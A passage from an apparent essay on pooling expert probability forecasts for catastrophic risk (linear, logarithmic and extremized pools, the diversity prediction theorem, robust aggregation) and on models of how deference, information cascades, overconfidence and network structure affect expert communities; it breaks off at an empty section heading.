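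The starting point matters too. If both experts had started at 10% and moved up to 25%, the same essay notes, the combined answer would be 50%. With b for the shared starting odds, the rule is

O = b × (o₁/b) × (o₂/b) × … × (oₙ/b).

Dietrich and List call pools of this kind multiplicative. For the panel of five, this rule gives 0.0013% if all the forecasters started at 1%, 12% if they started at 0.1%, and 99.9% if they started at 0.01%. In the last case, four forecasters would each have found independent evidence, some of it very strong, that the catastrophe is more likely than they had thought. Few people would believe that of a real panel, whose members have probably read many of the same papers.

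Advice differs on when to use the logarithmic pool. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research as favouring linear pooling for redundant information and logarithmic pooling for independent sources. Dietrich and List instead defend the logarithmic pool for people who have the same information but interpret it differently. They argue that if five people have read the same evidence and all say 1%, the group should say 1%, but if their evidence differs, the group should not just repeat the number they share. These positions are closer than they look. Log odds are the natural scale for adding up evidence, and the right amount of extremizing ranges from none to a factor of n, depending on how much of the evidence the forecasters already share.

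### One panel, opposite decisions

In the earlier example, the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the advisers put its probability at 10% and 0.1%, and the measure costs 30. The linear pool gives an expected loss of 50.5, so the government should buy the measure. The logarithmic pool gives a probability of 1.04% and an expected loss of only 10.4, so the government should refuse.

Higher stakes do not necessarily remove the conflict. Suppose the second adviser says one in a billion and the disaster would cost a million units. The linear pool is still 5%, so the expected loss is 50,000. The logarithmic pool is about one in 95,000, so the expected loss is only 10.5 and a government using it still refuses to spend 30. If the government thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, refusing is a serious mistake, since there is an even chance that the risk is 10%. But if the second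 adviser has seen laboratory results showing that the virus cannot spread, and the first has not, it would be a mistake to follow the linear pool and spend up to 50,000.

Even the linear pool can mislead if it is applied to the wrong quantity. Suppose the two advisers' figures are annual risks, and the government wants to know the chance of getting through a century without the disaster. The first adviser's figure implies a chance of almost zero, and the second's implies 90%. If the two are rival models with equal weight, the answer is the average, 45%. But averaging the annual risks to 5.05% and compounding that over 100 years gives 0.6%, and compounding the logarithmic pool's 1.04% gives 35%. When the forecasts come from rival models, the safe procedure is to calculate the quantity that matters under each model and then average the results.

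### Why no pool has every good property

A sensible pool should not depend on whether an official asks one broad question or several narrow ones, but the logarithmic pool does. Suppose two advisers consider a pandemic and a nuclear war, and for simplicity at most one of them can happen. The first gives the pandemic 10% and the war 0.1%, and the second gives the reverse, so both put the chance of a disaster at 10.1%. If the government asks only about "a disaster", the logarithmic pool is 10.1%, since the advisers agree. If it pools the three outcomes (pandemic, war, neither) and rescales them to add up to 100%, the chance of a disaster drops to 2.2%. An official could therefore make the reported risk smaller by splitting it into parts. The linear pool gives 10.1% either way.

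The linear pool has a different defect. Its result depends on whether the forecasts are averaged before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a warning sign appears that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. The adviser at 10% moves to 53% and the adviser at 0.1% moves to 1%, for an average of 27%. If the government had averaged the two forecasts first and then updated, its estimate would have risen from 5.05% to 35%. The logarithmic pool gives 9.5% in either order, because multiplying each adviser's odds by ten multiplies their geometric mean by ten. Dietrich and List point out that a pool without this property lets someone influence the result by choosing when to disclose a fact.

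These two defects are connected. Dietrich and List report that, with three or more possible outcomes, only linear pools both preserve unanimous opinions and base the pooled probability of each event solely on the forecasts for that event. But the result of a linear pool generally depends on whether forecasters update before or after pooling, so the only way to keep both properties and avoid this dependence is to copy one forecaster and ignore the rest.

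The linear pool can be defended by updating the weights as well as the forecasts. Suppose the warning sign appears half the time before a disaster and 5% of the time otherwise. The first adviser's forecast then implied a 9.5% chance of seeing it and the second's a 5.0% chance, so its appearance is evidence that the first adviser has the better model. Bayes's rule raises the first adviser's weight from 50% to 65%, and the weighted average of the updated forecasts is 35%, the same as if the government had averaged the forecasts before updating. The order matters only if the government keeps the weights fixed, which makes little sense if the weights are probabilities that each model is right.

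Weighting experts by their field causes a related difficulty. Dietrich and List note that if the weights in a linear pool vary by event, the pooled probabilities may no longer add up properly. A pool that gives a virologist more weight on pandemics and a military analyst more weight on war may have this problem, even though such weights seem natural.

### The argument over averaging odds

The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because the linear pool discards information in extreme forecasts. If one person says 10% and a better-informed person says one in 1,000, the linear pool is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the second person says one in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.33%. Sevilla also values this method's consistency under updating, and cites tests on resolved questions in which it did well.

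*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that averaging log odds breaks the rule that probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log odds for each event separately gives 32.5% three times, or 97.4% in total. Rescaling the total to 100% gives a third each, but then the first event's probability depends on whether anybody asked about the others. The median does worse, giving 25% each, or 75% in total. The essay also argues that no rule that breaks additivity can be right, whereas the linear pool is exactly right for rival models.

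It also objects to the claim that extreme forecasts carry more information. Two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert makes the more surprising claim and presumably has some reason for it, even though the first expert's probability for that sequence is far more extreme. Extreme forecasts may also be careless, and a single unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount, while it can move an average of many probabilities only slightly.

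Readers of the essay answered with examples that favour each side. Two of them use the same ten probabilities, so nobody can tell the cases apart from the numbers alone. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in 10. The linear pool is 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader kept the numbers but changed the question to whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up and finds that it is in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here one in 10 is sensible, and the logarithmic pool of about one in 20 million is absurd.

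A third reader simulated a case that favours averaging log odds. In it, the probability of an event drifts up and down as news arrives, and each expert sees it at a random, unknown moment. Experts who look later know everything the earlier ones knew, and their forecasts tend to be more extreme because more has happened. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Extremizing would have been a mistake because the experts' information overlaps completely.

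Sevilla has since accepted part of the criticism. He would use the linear pool for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and keep the geometric mean for people who have already weighed all the arguments they know. He suggests leaving out badly calibrated outliers or using the median. The remaining disagreement is about ordinary panels, where some forecasters know more and some are careless, but nobody knows which.

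For catastrophes, the lowest forecast deserves particular suspicion because very low probabilities are the hardest to justify. Without a correction, it also has the most influence on the logarithmic pool. Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments, with the same illustrative figures as before, would raise the forecast of one in ten billion to about one in a million, and the logarithmic pool from 0.04% back to 0.27%.

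### The diversity prediction theorem

Any of these disputes might lead a government to give up on pooling and follow one adviser. A result by the social scientist Scott Page is a common argument for averaging instead. It states that

crowd error = average error − diversity,

where the errors are squared and diversity is the variance of the forecasts.

The proof takes a few lines. Let θ be the true value, sᵢ each person's forecast and c the mean of the n forecasts. Each person's error splits into two parts, sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ). Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone gives

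(1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(c − θ) × (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c).

The last term is zero, because deviations from the mean cancel out. Moving the variance to the other side leaves

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)².

If the panel's catastrophe does not happen, θ = 0 and the average squared error is 0.0085. Subtracting the variance, 0.0058, gives the crowd's error, 0.0027. Since variance is never negative, the linear pool's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), the same equation holds for a family of error measures called Bregman divergences.

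The logarithmic pool has a matching guarantee under the logarithmic score. If two advisers forecast 10% and 0.1%, the pool's penalty is 0.043 lower than their average penalty, whether or not the disaster happens. Preferring one of the two scores is therefore a reason to prefer the pool that goes with it. Someone who cares about the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001%, perhaps because cheap precautions are common, has some reason to use a pool that responds to that difference.

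The theorem does not show that the crowd beats most of its members. If the catastrophe does not happen, four of the panel's five forecasters beat the linear pool, because their estimates were all below its 5.2%. The theorem also does not show that a forecaster should move towards the average. The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects to treating the theorem, a piece of rearranged algebra, as an argument for modesty.

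It also doesn't show that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes the political theorist Hélène Landemore for writing that a unit of extra diversity reduces collective error as much as a unit of extra ability. Changing the forecasts to raise their variance also changes their average error. If the panel's highest forecaster moves from 20% to 90% and the event doesn't happen, the variance rises about 22-fold and the crowd's error rises about 14-fold. Page himself wrote that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

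His lecture slides also give a version for the error a crowd can expect before anyone knows the forecasts:

expected squared error = B² + (1/n) Var + ((n − 1)/n) Cov.

B is the bias the forecasters share, Var is the average variance of their individual errors, and Cov is the average covariance between them. Adding forecasters shrinks the variance term towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the bias and barely changes the covariance term. If a thousand forecasters all rely on the same flawed study, averaging their estimates won't remove the error they share.

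### Why extremizing can help

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious. The first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best available estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%.

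The same thing happens near zero. Suppose the best estimate is 1%, and half the panel puts the odds ten times too high and the other half ten times too low. Their forecasts are 9.2% and 0.1%, which average 4.6%. Extremizing this average with *a* set to about 1.5 brings it back to 1%. The logarithmic pool gives 1% without correction, and Baron and colleagues note that the median also avoids this distortion.

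Their second reason applies to every pool. A forecaster who knows she is missing information will sensibly move her estimate toward 50%. If her evidence points to 80%, for example, she may say 60%. When many forecasters do this and each is missing something different, the group has more information than its average confidence suggests. In Baron and colleagues' model, moving toward 50% multiplies each person's log odds by a constant c between 0 and 1, and extremizing with a = 1/c reverses it. If everyone has all the available information, c is 1 and no correction is necessary.

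They estimated a from 80 yes-or-no questions about world events, part of a study with more than 2,000 forecasters. The best value for the median was 1.78 among people who rated themselves more expert on a question and 2.34 among the rest. This fits the idea that experts hold back less because they think they are missing less. For the mean, which also needs correcting for the ends of the scale, the values were 2.43 and 3.08. The same team later found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. Sevilla's essay *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that a is an extra number for the analyst to choose. Choosing it after seeing the outcomes can make the method look better than it is.

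The formula has a more serious problem with rare catastrophes. It moves forecasts away from 50%, as if a person with no information would say 50%, but for the chance of a disaster this century they might start much lower. Suppose they start at 0.01%. The logarithmic pool of 0.27% is then already a sign that the forecasters know something alarming, and moving it further from 0.01% with a = 1.5 gives 1.4%. Moving it away from 50% with the same a gives 0.014%. The choice of starting point changes the direction of the correction, and the two answers differ by a factor of about 100.

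### How well any formula can do

The right way to combine forecasts depends on what the forecasters know. Computer scientists have studied which methods do well when the person combining the forecasts doesn't know what the forecasters know, a problem they call robust aggregation. They judge each method by its worst-case performance.

Without assumptions about the experts' information, no method of combining their forecasts is sure to improve on the starting estimate. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, describe two experts who each see a separate coin flip and must predict whether the two coins differ. Each says 50% whatever they see, so their forecasts reveal nothing, even though together they have enough information to know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that each further piece of information is worth less than the one before,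 in a precise sense they call projective substitutes. Someone with all the experts' information could improve on the starting estimate, and they measure what share of that improvement each method is sure to achieve.

With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of the possible improvement. Averaging guarantees about 34%, and no method that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. Someone who also knows the starting estimate can guarantee 41% by averaging the forecasts and moving the result away from that estimate. These shares shrink with more experts, and the guarantee from averaging is never more than about twice the guarantee from picking one at random.

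*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies two experts whose information is independent once the underlying situation is fixed. A simple formula that combines log odds has an expected Brier penalty at most 0.0255 above that of someone who knows everything, and no formula can guarantee less than about 0.0234. Without the independence assumption, the best possible guarantee is 0.25, which can be achieved by ignoring both experts and always saying 50%. Even the 0.0255 guarantee allows a typical error of about 16 percentage points, which is too large to help choose between 1% and 0.01% for a rare disaster.

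Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers can get around some of these limits. Frongillo and colleagues imagine forecasters who each see a private clue and one clue they all share, where the true quantity is the sum of the shared clue and all the private ones. Suppose the shared clue is 2 and three forecasters' private clues are 1, −1 and 3. Each expects the others' private clues to be zero on average, so they report 3, 1 and 5. These average 3, but the true total is 5. If the first forecaster is asked what the second will report, she answers 2, because she knows the shared clue and expects the second's private clue to be zero on average. Subtracting 2 from each report gives the private clues, and adding those to the shared clue gives 5.

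In the general model, asking n experts n well-chosen questions recovers everything they know between them. With only d questions, even the best method can lose a share 1 − d/n of the possible improvement in the worst case, which is 40% for three questions and five experts. Some of the questions are hard to answer because they ask experts to predict what others think, and sometimes what others think about others. The method also assumes that the experts know how their colleagues' information relates to their own. But the basic question is easy to ask. Asking the forecaster at 20% what she expects the others to say, and why, could show whether she knows about the evidence behind the forecast of 0.0001%.

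Long records can also help. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give an example with three equally common situations. One calibrated expert says 30% in the first two and 70% in the third. Another says 10% in the first and 60% in the other two. Since the first situation has a risk of 10% and the first two average 30%, the second must have a risk of 50%. Combining the two experts therefore gives forecasts of 10%, 50% and 70%, which neither had alone. Tang and Zhang show that a computer can build such a combined expert efficiently if its forecasts may include some randomness, but that the problem is computationally intractable in general without it. Hospitals might have enough past cases for this method, but nobody has such a record for unprecedented catastrophes.

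### What one number hides

A linear pool of 5.2% could come from the panel of five or from five people who all said 5.2%. A reader who sees only the pooled figure cannot tell which, recalculate it with different weights, or find out that one person's forecast accounts for most of it. In a split panel, the pooled number may also be one that nobody believes, such as 5.05% or 1.04% when the two advisers say 10% and 0.1%.

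One alternative is to preserve the disagreement in the combined estimate. The survey *Opinion Pooling* covers this approach, which uses imprecise probabilities, alongside the linear and multiplicative methods. For the panel of five, the simplest version is to report the whole range, from 0.0001% to 20%. This avoids false precision, but only the two most extreme forecasters affect the result.

The spread between estimates also affects how quickly a government should revise its own. Suppose 10% and 0.1% are annual risks from two equally trusted models, and ten years pass without the disaster. This had a 35% chance under the first model and a 99% chance under the second, so the weight on the first falls from 50% to 26%, and the linear pool falls from 5.05% to 2.7%. If both models had given 5.05%, the estimate would not have changed.

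## Models of how disagreement and overconfidence affect a community

Forecasters read one another's work and often revise their estimates before anyone collects them. This affects how reliable the combined estimate is, but pooling formulas take each forecast as given. Researchers study this influence with models of epistemic communities, which are groups of two or more people who investigate the same questions and learn from one another's results and opinions.

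### When an equally informed person disagrees

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two virologists are peers, and one puts the chance of a man-made pandemic this century at 1% while the other puts it at 10%. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that each should give the other's conclusion the same weight as her own. Weatherson (2013) discusses a version of this "equal weight view" in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, in which each peer moves halfway to the other's probability. Both virologists would then end up at 5.5%, which is the linear pool of their estimates with equal weights.

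Elga's main argument is that denying the view leads to an absurdity. Suppose the two virologists disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions and never find out the answers. If the virologist at 1% favours her own judgement each time, she will conclude that she was right in most cases, perhaps 14 of 20, and therefore that she is the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagree, and her colleague could use the same reasoning to conclude the opposite.

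Elga denies that the view requires people to suspend judgement on almost every interesting question, although clever and well-informed people disagree about most of them. He argues that opponents in large disputes rarely regard each other as peers. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected moral questions too, so each already thinks the other judges such matters badly. The same is probably true of people who disagree about catastrophes, since their estimates depend on wider views about technology and government. Elga's reply keeps the view from leading to general scepticism, but it also lets people discount the critics who differ from them most.

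Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out what the evidence supports. Suppose the virologists' evidence really supports 1%, and the one at 10% misread a table. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 5.5%, even the one who read the table correctly. If both had misread it, they would agree on 10%, which would be reasonable on this view. Kelly proposes a "total evidence view", on which the original evidence still counts alongside the fact that a peer disagrees. The virologist who read the table correctly should then move less than her colleague. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* addresses Kelly's objection but concludes that something close to equal weight must be correct.

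Kelly is right that a mistake doesn't become reasonable because two people share it. But each virologist thinks she read the table correctly, so neither can use his view to decide how far to move her estimate. His view does imply that they should reread the table before averaging their estimates, because rereading could expose a mistake that averaging would hide.

Weatherson raises the problem of applying the equal weight view to itself. Many able philosophers reject the view, so anyone who holds it has to become less confident in it. A person who is certain of the view and meets one peer who is certain that it is false should drop to 50% confidence. A defender could exempt the view from its own rule, but would then have to explain why this disputed opinion deserves special treatment.

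Some forecasters avoid choosing between deference and independence by reporting two numbers: an independent impression, which is the probability they would give from their own reading of the evidence, and an all-things-considered view, which takes account of what other people think. The virologist at 1% could give that as her impression and say that she would bet at 5.5%. The 5.5% is the better guide to her own decisions, while her impression is more useful to anyone pooling her opinion with other people's.

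### How deference counts the same evidence many times

Suppose ten advisers all put the chance of the pandemic at 1%. One of them runs a study, gets a result that is 11 times as likely if the pandemic is coming as if it is not, and moves to 10%. The other nine have no new evidence of their own, but they trust her and move to 10% as well. All ten have behaved sensibly, and 10% is the right estimate given what they know.

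An official who hears 10% from ten advisers may mistake them for independent sources. If she counts just three of them as independent, the multiplicative rule for separate evidence gives her an estimate of 93%, and if she counts all ten, she will be almost certain that the pandemic is coming. Had the advisers given their impressions instead, she would have heard 1% nine times and 10% once. She would still need to ask what each figure was based on, because averaging them gives 1.9%, which is too low.

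Repeated conversation makes this worse. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews network epistemology, the study of how connections between people affect their beliefs. One of the field's oldest models is a repeated linear pool, in which everyone replaces their estimate each round with the average of their own and their neighbours' estimates. No new information arrives, but people count their neighbours' opinions again in every round, and the group ends up giving the most weight to whoever has the most connections.

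The panel of five forecasters at 20%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.0001% settles on the linear pool of 5.2% if they all talk to one another. If four of them talk only to the fifth, the fifth's estimate gets a weight of 5/13 and each of the others gets 2/13. The group then agrees on 8.6% if the fifth is the forecaster at 20%, and on 4.0% if it is the forecaster at 0.0001%.

Under weak assumptions this process always ends in consensus, so a group's consensus is little evidence that it is right. Zollman reports that if everyone is equally reliable, groups do best when everyone has the same number of connections. If some people are more reliable than others, they should have more connections. For catastrophic risks, few people have track records that show how reliable they are.

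### Information cascades

People in the averaging model follow a crude rule, but *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a community can also go wrong when everyone reasons perfectly. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so their own choices no longer reveal their private information.

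Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and regulators in different countries decide one after another whether to approve it. Each has a private study that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the studies' errors are independent. Regulators can see earlier decisions but not the studies behind them.

Ann decides first, so she follows her study, and everyone can tell from her decision what it found. Bob decides next. If his study agrees with Ann's, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two studies cancel out, leaving him at 50%, and he tosses a coin.

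Suppose Ann and Bob have both approved, and Carol decides third. Ann's approval multiplies the odds of safety by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Bob's approval is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. After Ann's approval, he would approve 85% of the time if the technology is safe and 65% of the time if it is dangerous, so his approval multiplies the odds by 1.31. Together the two approvals make the odds about 3 to 1 in favour of safety. If Carol's own study points to danger, the odds fall to 1.31 to 1, but they still favour safety, so she approves.

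Dan, who is fourth, knows that Carol would have approved whatever her study found, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was and also approves, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had both rejected the technology, everyone after them would have rejected it too. If they had disagreed, their decisions would have cancelled out, and Carol would have relied on her own study, as Ann did.

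The chance of a wrong herd follows from the first two decisions. If the technology is safe, Ann and Bob both approve with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and both reject with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the process restarts. The herd is therefore right with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%. For studies of accuracy p, the general formula is

P(correct herd) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

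The herd is wrong about 25% of the time, whether it has ten members or ten million. A regulator who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing the others' decisions hardly helps. If regulators published their studies instead, the majority of 11 studies would be right 92% of the time, and the majority of a hundred would almost never be wrong.

A slightly better expert can make the outcome worse. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's study is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than anyone else's. When Bob's study conflicts with hers, he copies her instead of tossing a coin. Everyone else copies her too, so the group is right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, as judges in some US Navy courts still do.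 Hearing the most senior member last lets a panel use what its junior members know.

Herds also break easily. Even if fifty countries have approved the technology, their approvals together provide no more evidence than Ann's and Bob's alone. If someone publishes a study as accurate as theirs that points to danger, the odds of safety fall to 1.31 to 1, and the next regulator whose own study also points to danger will reject the technology. One modest result can therefore end a long-standing consensus, even though everyone acts rationally throughout.

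Cascades depend on people revealing only a coarse choice. If regulators announced exact probabilities instead, Ann would say 70% or 30%. After Ann's 70%, Bob would say 84% or 50%, and everyone could work out what his study found. Later regulators would keep learning, and no cascade would form. This is a strong argument for asking experts for numbers instead of verdicts. Zollman mentions that a group will also eventually reach the truth if there is always some chance that a person will receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any herd's choices.

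Adding a compromise option doesn't necessarily help, because people may choose it whatever their evidence shows. Suppose regulators can also approve the technology with restrictions, and the penalty is the square of the distance between their choice and the right one, with rejection at 0, restrictions at ½ and approval at 1. Ann thinks the chance of safety is 70% or 30%, depending on her study. In both cases, restrictions have an expected penalty of 0.25, while the better of the other two options has 0.30. She chooses restrictions either way, so her choice reveals nothing about her study. Everyone after her does the same, which hides their findings as completely as imitation would.

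### Overconfident people who ignore the herd

*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) argues that overconfidence survives because overconfident people's decisions give others information. Its "entrepreneurs" overestimate the accuracy of their private information and act on it instead of following the herd. Later people benefit from what these decisions reveal, but the entrepreneurs make more mistakes than those who follow the herd, so they fail more often.

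A tiny amount of overconfidence is enough to help. Suppose Bob believes his study is slightly more accurate than Ann's, although both are right 70% of the time. When the studies conflict, he follows his own instead of tossing a coin. Carol can now tell what both studies found, and the herd is right 81% of the time instead of 75%. Bob loses nothing, because when the studies conflict he has a 50% chance of being right either way. If every regulator who would otherwise toss a coin did the same, the herd would be right 84% of the time.

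After that, overconfidence starts to make people less accurate. Someone who ignores a herd that is right 75% of the time is herself right only 70% of the time. The group benefits only if what everyone else learns from her outweighs her extra mistakes.

A simplified version shows the balance. Suppose a few people decide first and follow their own studies, and everyone else follows the majority of those decisions. With studies that are right 70% of the time, the best number of independent deciders is:

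| Group size | People who should follow their own study | Share of group | Average accuracy of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 77% |
| 100 | 19 | 19% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 43 | 4% | 98% |

The best share of independent deciders falls as the group grows, because each independent decision informs more people. It also depends on how accurate the private information is. If the studies were right 90% of the time, a group of 100 would need only seven independent deciders.

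Bernardo and Welch add a third factor, the degree of overconfidence. Suppose Ann and Bob have both approved a technology, and Carol's study, which has a 70% chance of being right, suggests that the technology is dangerous. If she puts that chance at 75%, she still thinks approval is slightly more likely to be correct, and she joins the herd. If she puts it at 80%, she rejects the technology. Mild overconfidence therefore breaks only weak herds, but extreme overconfidence also breaks strong ones, which are usually right.

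These people don't need to be overconfident for the group to benefit. Someone who knew that the herd was probably right could still vote according to her own study to help the group. Zollman notes that some people in laboratory versions of the game do act on their private information, though experiments have not established whether they mean to help others. Asking everyone for an independent impression before anyone speaks would give the group the same information without anyone making worse decisions.

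### Why sparser communication can help

In a cascade, a group fails to use information its members already have. A community can also stop gathering information too soon. Zollman (2007, 2010) studied this second problem with a model called a two-armed bandit. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who can prescribe an old drug or a new one.

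The old drug works 50% of the time, and everyone knows this. The new drug works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, she gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, then updates by Bayes's rule on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Doctors who use the old drug produce no information about the new one, so if everyone gives up on the new drug, nobody will ever discover the mistake.

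Bad luck can easily cause this. Suppose a doctor gives the new drug to 1,000 patients and it succeeds in 485, about one standard deviation below the expected 501. Each success multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by 0.501/0.499, and each failure divides them by the same amount. With 30 more failures than successes, the odds fall by about 11%. A doctor who was 52% sure that the new drug was better is now 49% sure and abandons it. If every doctor sees this result and no other data, all those who were between 50% and 53% sure abandon the new drug at once.

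Suppose the doctors form a ring in which each sees only her two neighbours' results and her own. Only three people then see the same unlucky results, including the doctor who got them. The others keep testing the new drug, and their results can later persuade the doctors who gave up on it to try it again. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups were more likely to settle on the better drug, while fully connected groups settled faster. Sparse connections helped because they kept the doctors disagreeing long enough to produce more data. Stronger initial opinions have the same effect, since a single bad result doesn't change the doctors' minds.

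Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings, usually at least 10,000 times each, and found this "Zollman effect" only in a small range of them. For ten doctors with 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and gone at 52.5%. Adding doctors or patients per round also reduced the advantage. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

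Zollman had thought that the ranking of networks would hold for any difference between the drugs. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse in this model, but for most settings they could detect no difference between the networks. Sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, there are few researchers and each batch of data is small, and otherwise it slows everyone down.

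They also point out that it would be odd to restrict the flow of data when data is scarce. A community could instead share everything and ask for more evidence before it abandons a theory, or have some members keep testing the unpopular option. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, every doctor usually chooses the drug that has done better so far, but tries the other one with a fixed probability. Sparse networks did better when doctors experimented about 5% of the time, and full communication did better when they experimented about 35% of the time. If a community already pays people to explore, limiting communication adds little.

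### Stubbornness and bias

Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and discount evidence that doesn't, can also make a disagreement persist. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) adds it to a similar bandit model. When a researcher receives a colleague's result, she calculates λ, how probable that result would be if her current beliefs were correct. She accepts it with probability λᵗ, where t measures her intolerance. At t = 0 she accepts everything. If λ is 0.05, she accepts the result 22% of the time at t = 0.5 and 5% of the time at t = 1. She always accepts her own results.

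Groups with this moderate bias settled on the better option more often than unbiased groups, and more bias helped more within the range tested. This held for different network shapes and for a cruder version in which researchers looked only at which theory a result supported. The cause is the same as in the Zollman effect. Researchers who are less swayed by a colleague's unlucky results keep collecting data, and some of them turn out to be right.

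Gabriel and O'Connor then made the bias stricter by having researchers in the model discard every result whose probability fell below a fixed cut-off. Groups often split into permanent camps that ignored each other's data. With a strict cut-off, fewer researchers ended up with true beliefs than in groups with little bias, although a mild cut-off sometimes helped slightly.

The two versions differ less than it sounds. Moderate bias always leads to consensus eventually, but sometimes only after a very long period of division. Gabriel and O'Connor note that stopping the simulations at an arbitrary time would have made the two kinds of bias look more alike. An observer who sees two entrenched camps can't tell whether their dispute will lead to discovery or continue forever.

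Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, found a benefit in a different kind of overconfidence. Their simulated people investigate a yes-or-no question, exchange opinions about it and keep updating how much they trust each source, including their own investigations. If someone believes a claim with probability C, and expects a source to be right with probability T, then after the source supports the claim her new probability is

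C·T / (C·T + (1 − C)(1 − T)).

She also trusts a source more when it supports what she already believed, and less when it surprises her.

Under these rules, a few unlucky early results can mislead a researcher for a long time. Suppose her investigations are right 60% of the time, but the first few happen to be wrong. She comes to doubt both the truth and her own methods. Once T, her trust in those methods, falls below 50%, the formula makes her treat a correct result as evidence for the opposite answer, so later correct results push her further from the truth. Vallinder and Olsson call this a "spiral of distrust". People who overrate their own methods are less likely to fall into it.

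Vallinder and Olsson measured the benefit of overconfidence by how much the average belief in the true answer rose during a simulation. For people who were right 60% of the time, raising their self-trust from 60% to 70% increased that gain by 70%. The same amount of overconfidence increased it by 19% for people who were right 70% of the time and by 9% for those who were right 80% of the time. Overrating other people rarely helped, because others' opinions partly reflected the random beliefs they had started with. Vallinder and Olsson take the results as some support for giving one's own investigations more weight than a peer's. But the simulations don't refute Elga, because the people in them keep receiving new results, whereas his peers have already seen all the evidence.

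Rouchier and Tanimura (2012), in *When overconfident agents slow down collective learning*, reached the opposite conclusion with another model. Each person has ten beliefs about the environment, each right or wrong. People meet in random pairs, and the more confident one leads, deciding how the pair acts. The action is more likely to succeed when the leader's beliefs are more accurate. After a success, the follower adopts one of the leader's beliefs. Overconfident people lead too often and never follow, and a small number of them can stop the whole group from learning properly.

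*Learning with Communication Barriers Due to Overconfidence* (Rouchier and Tanimura, 2016) makes the reason clearer with a simpler version. Everyone has a belief of 0, 1 or 2, and the truth is 2. People with more accurate beliefs are more persuasive, so if everyone talks to everyone, a large group almost certainly learns the truth. Overconfident people refuse to engage with anyone whose belief is more than one step from their own. Those at 0 can then learn only from those at 1, who gradually move to 2 or fall back to 0. Once nobody is left at 1, the people at 0 can never learn the truth. In a large group, some people will almost certainly remain wrong, and how many depends partly on how many started at 0.

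The models give different results because overconfidence has different effects in them. In Vallinder and Olsson's model, agents trust their own methods too much but keep investigating, and their results are right more often than not. In Rouchier and Tanimura's model, overconfident agents stop listening, and their influence comes from confidence instead of evidence. For an expert community, how sure members are therefore matters less than whether the sure ones keep collecting data, publish it and read the work of people who disagree. An expert who is 99% certain and shares every result may do less harm than one who is 80% certain and refuses to look at opposing evidence.

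### Whether the models fit catastrophic risk

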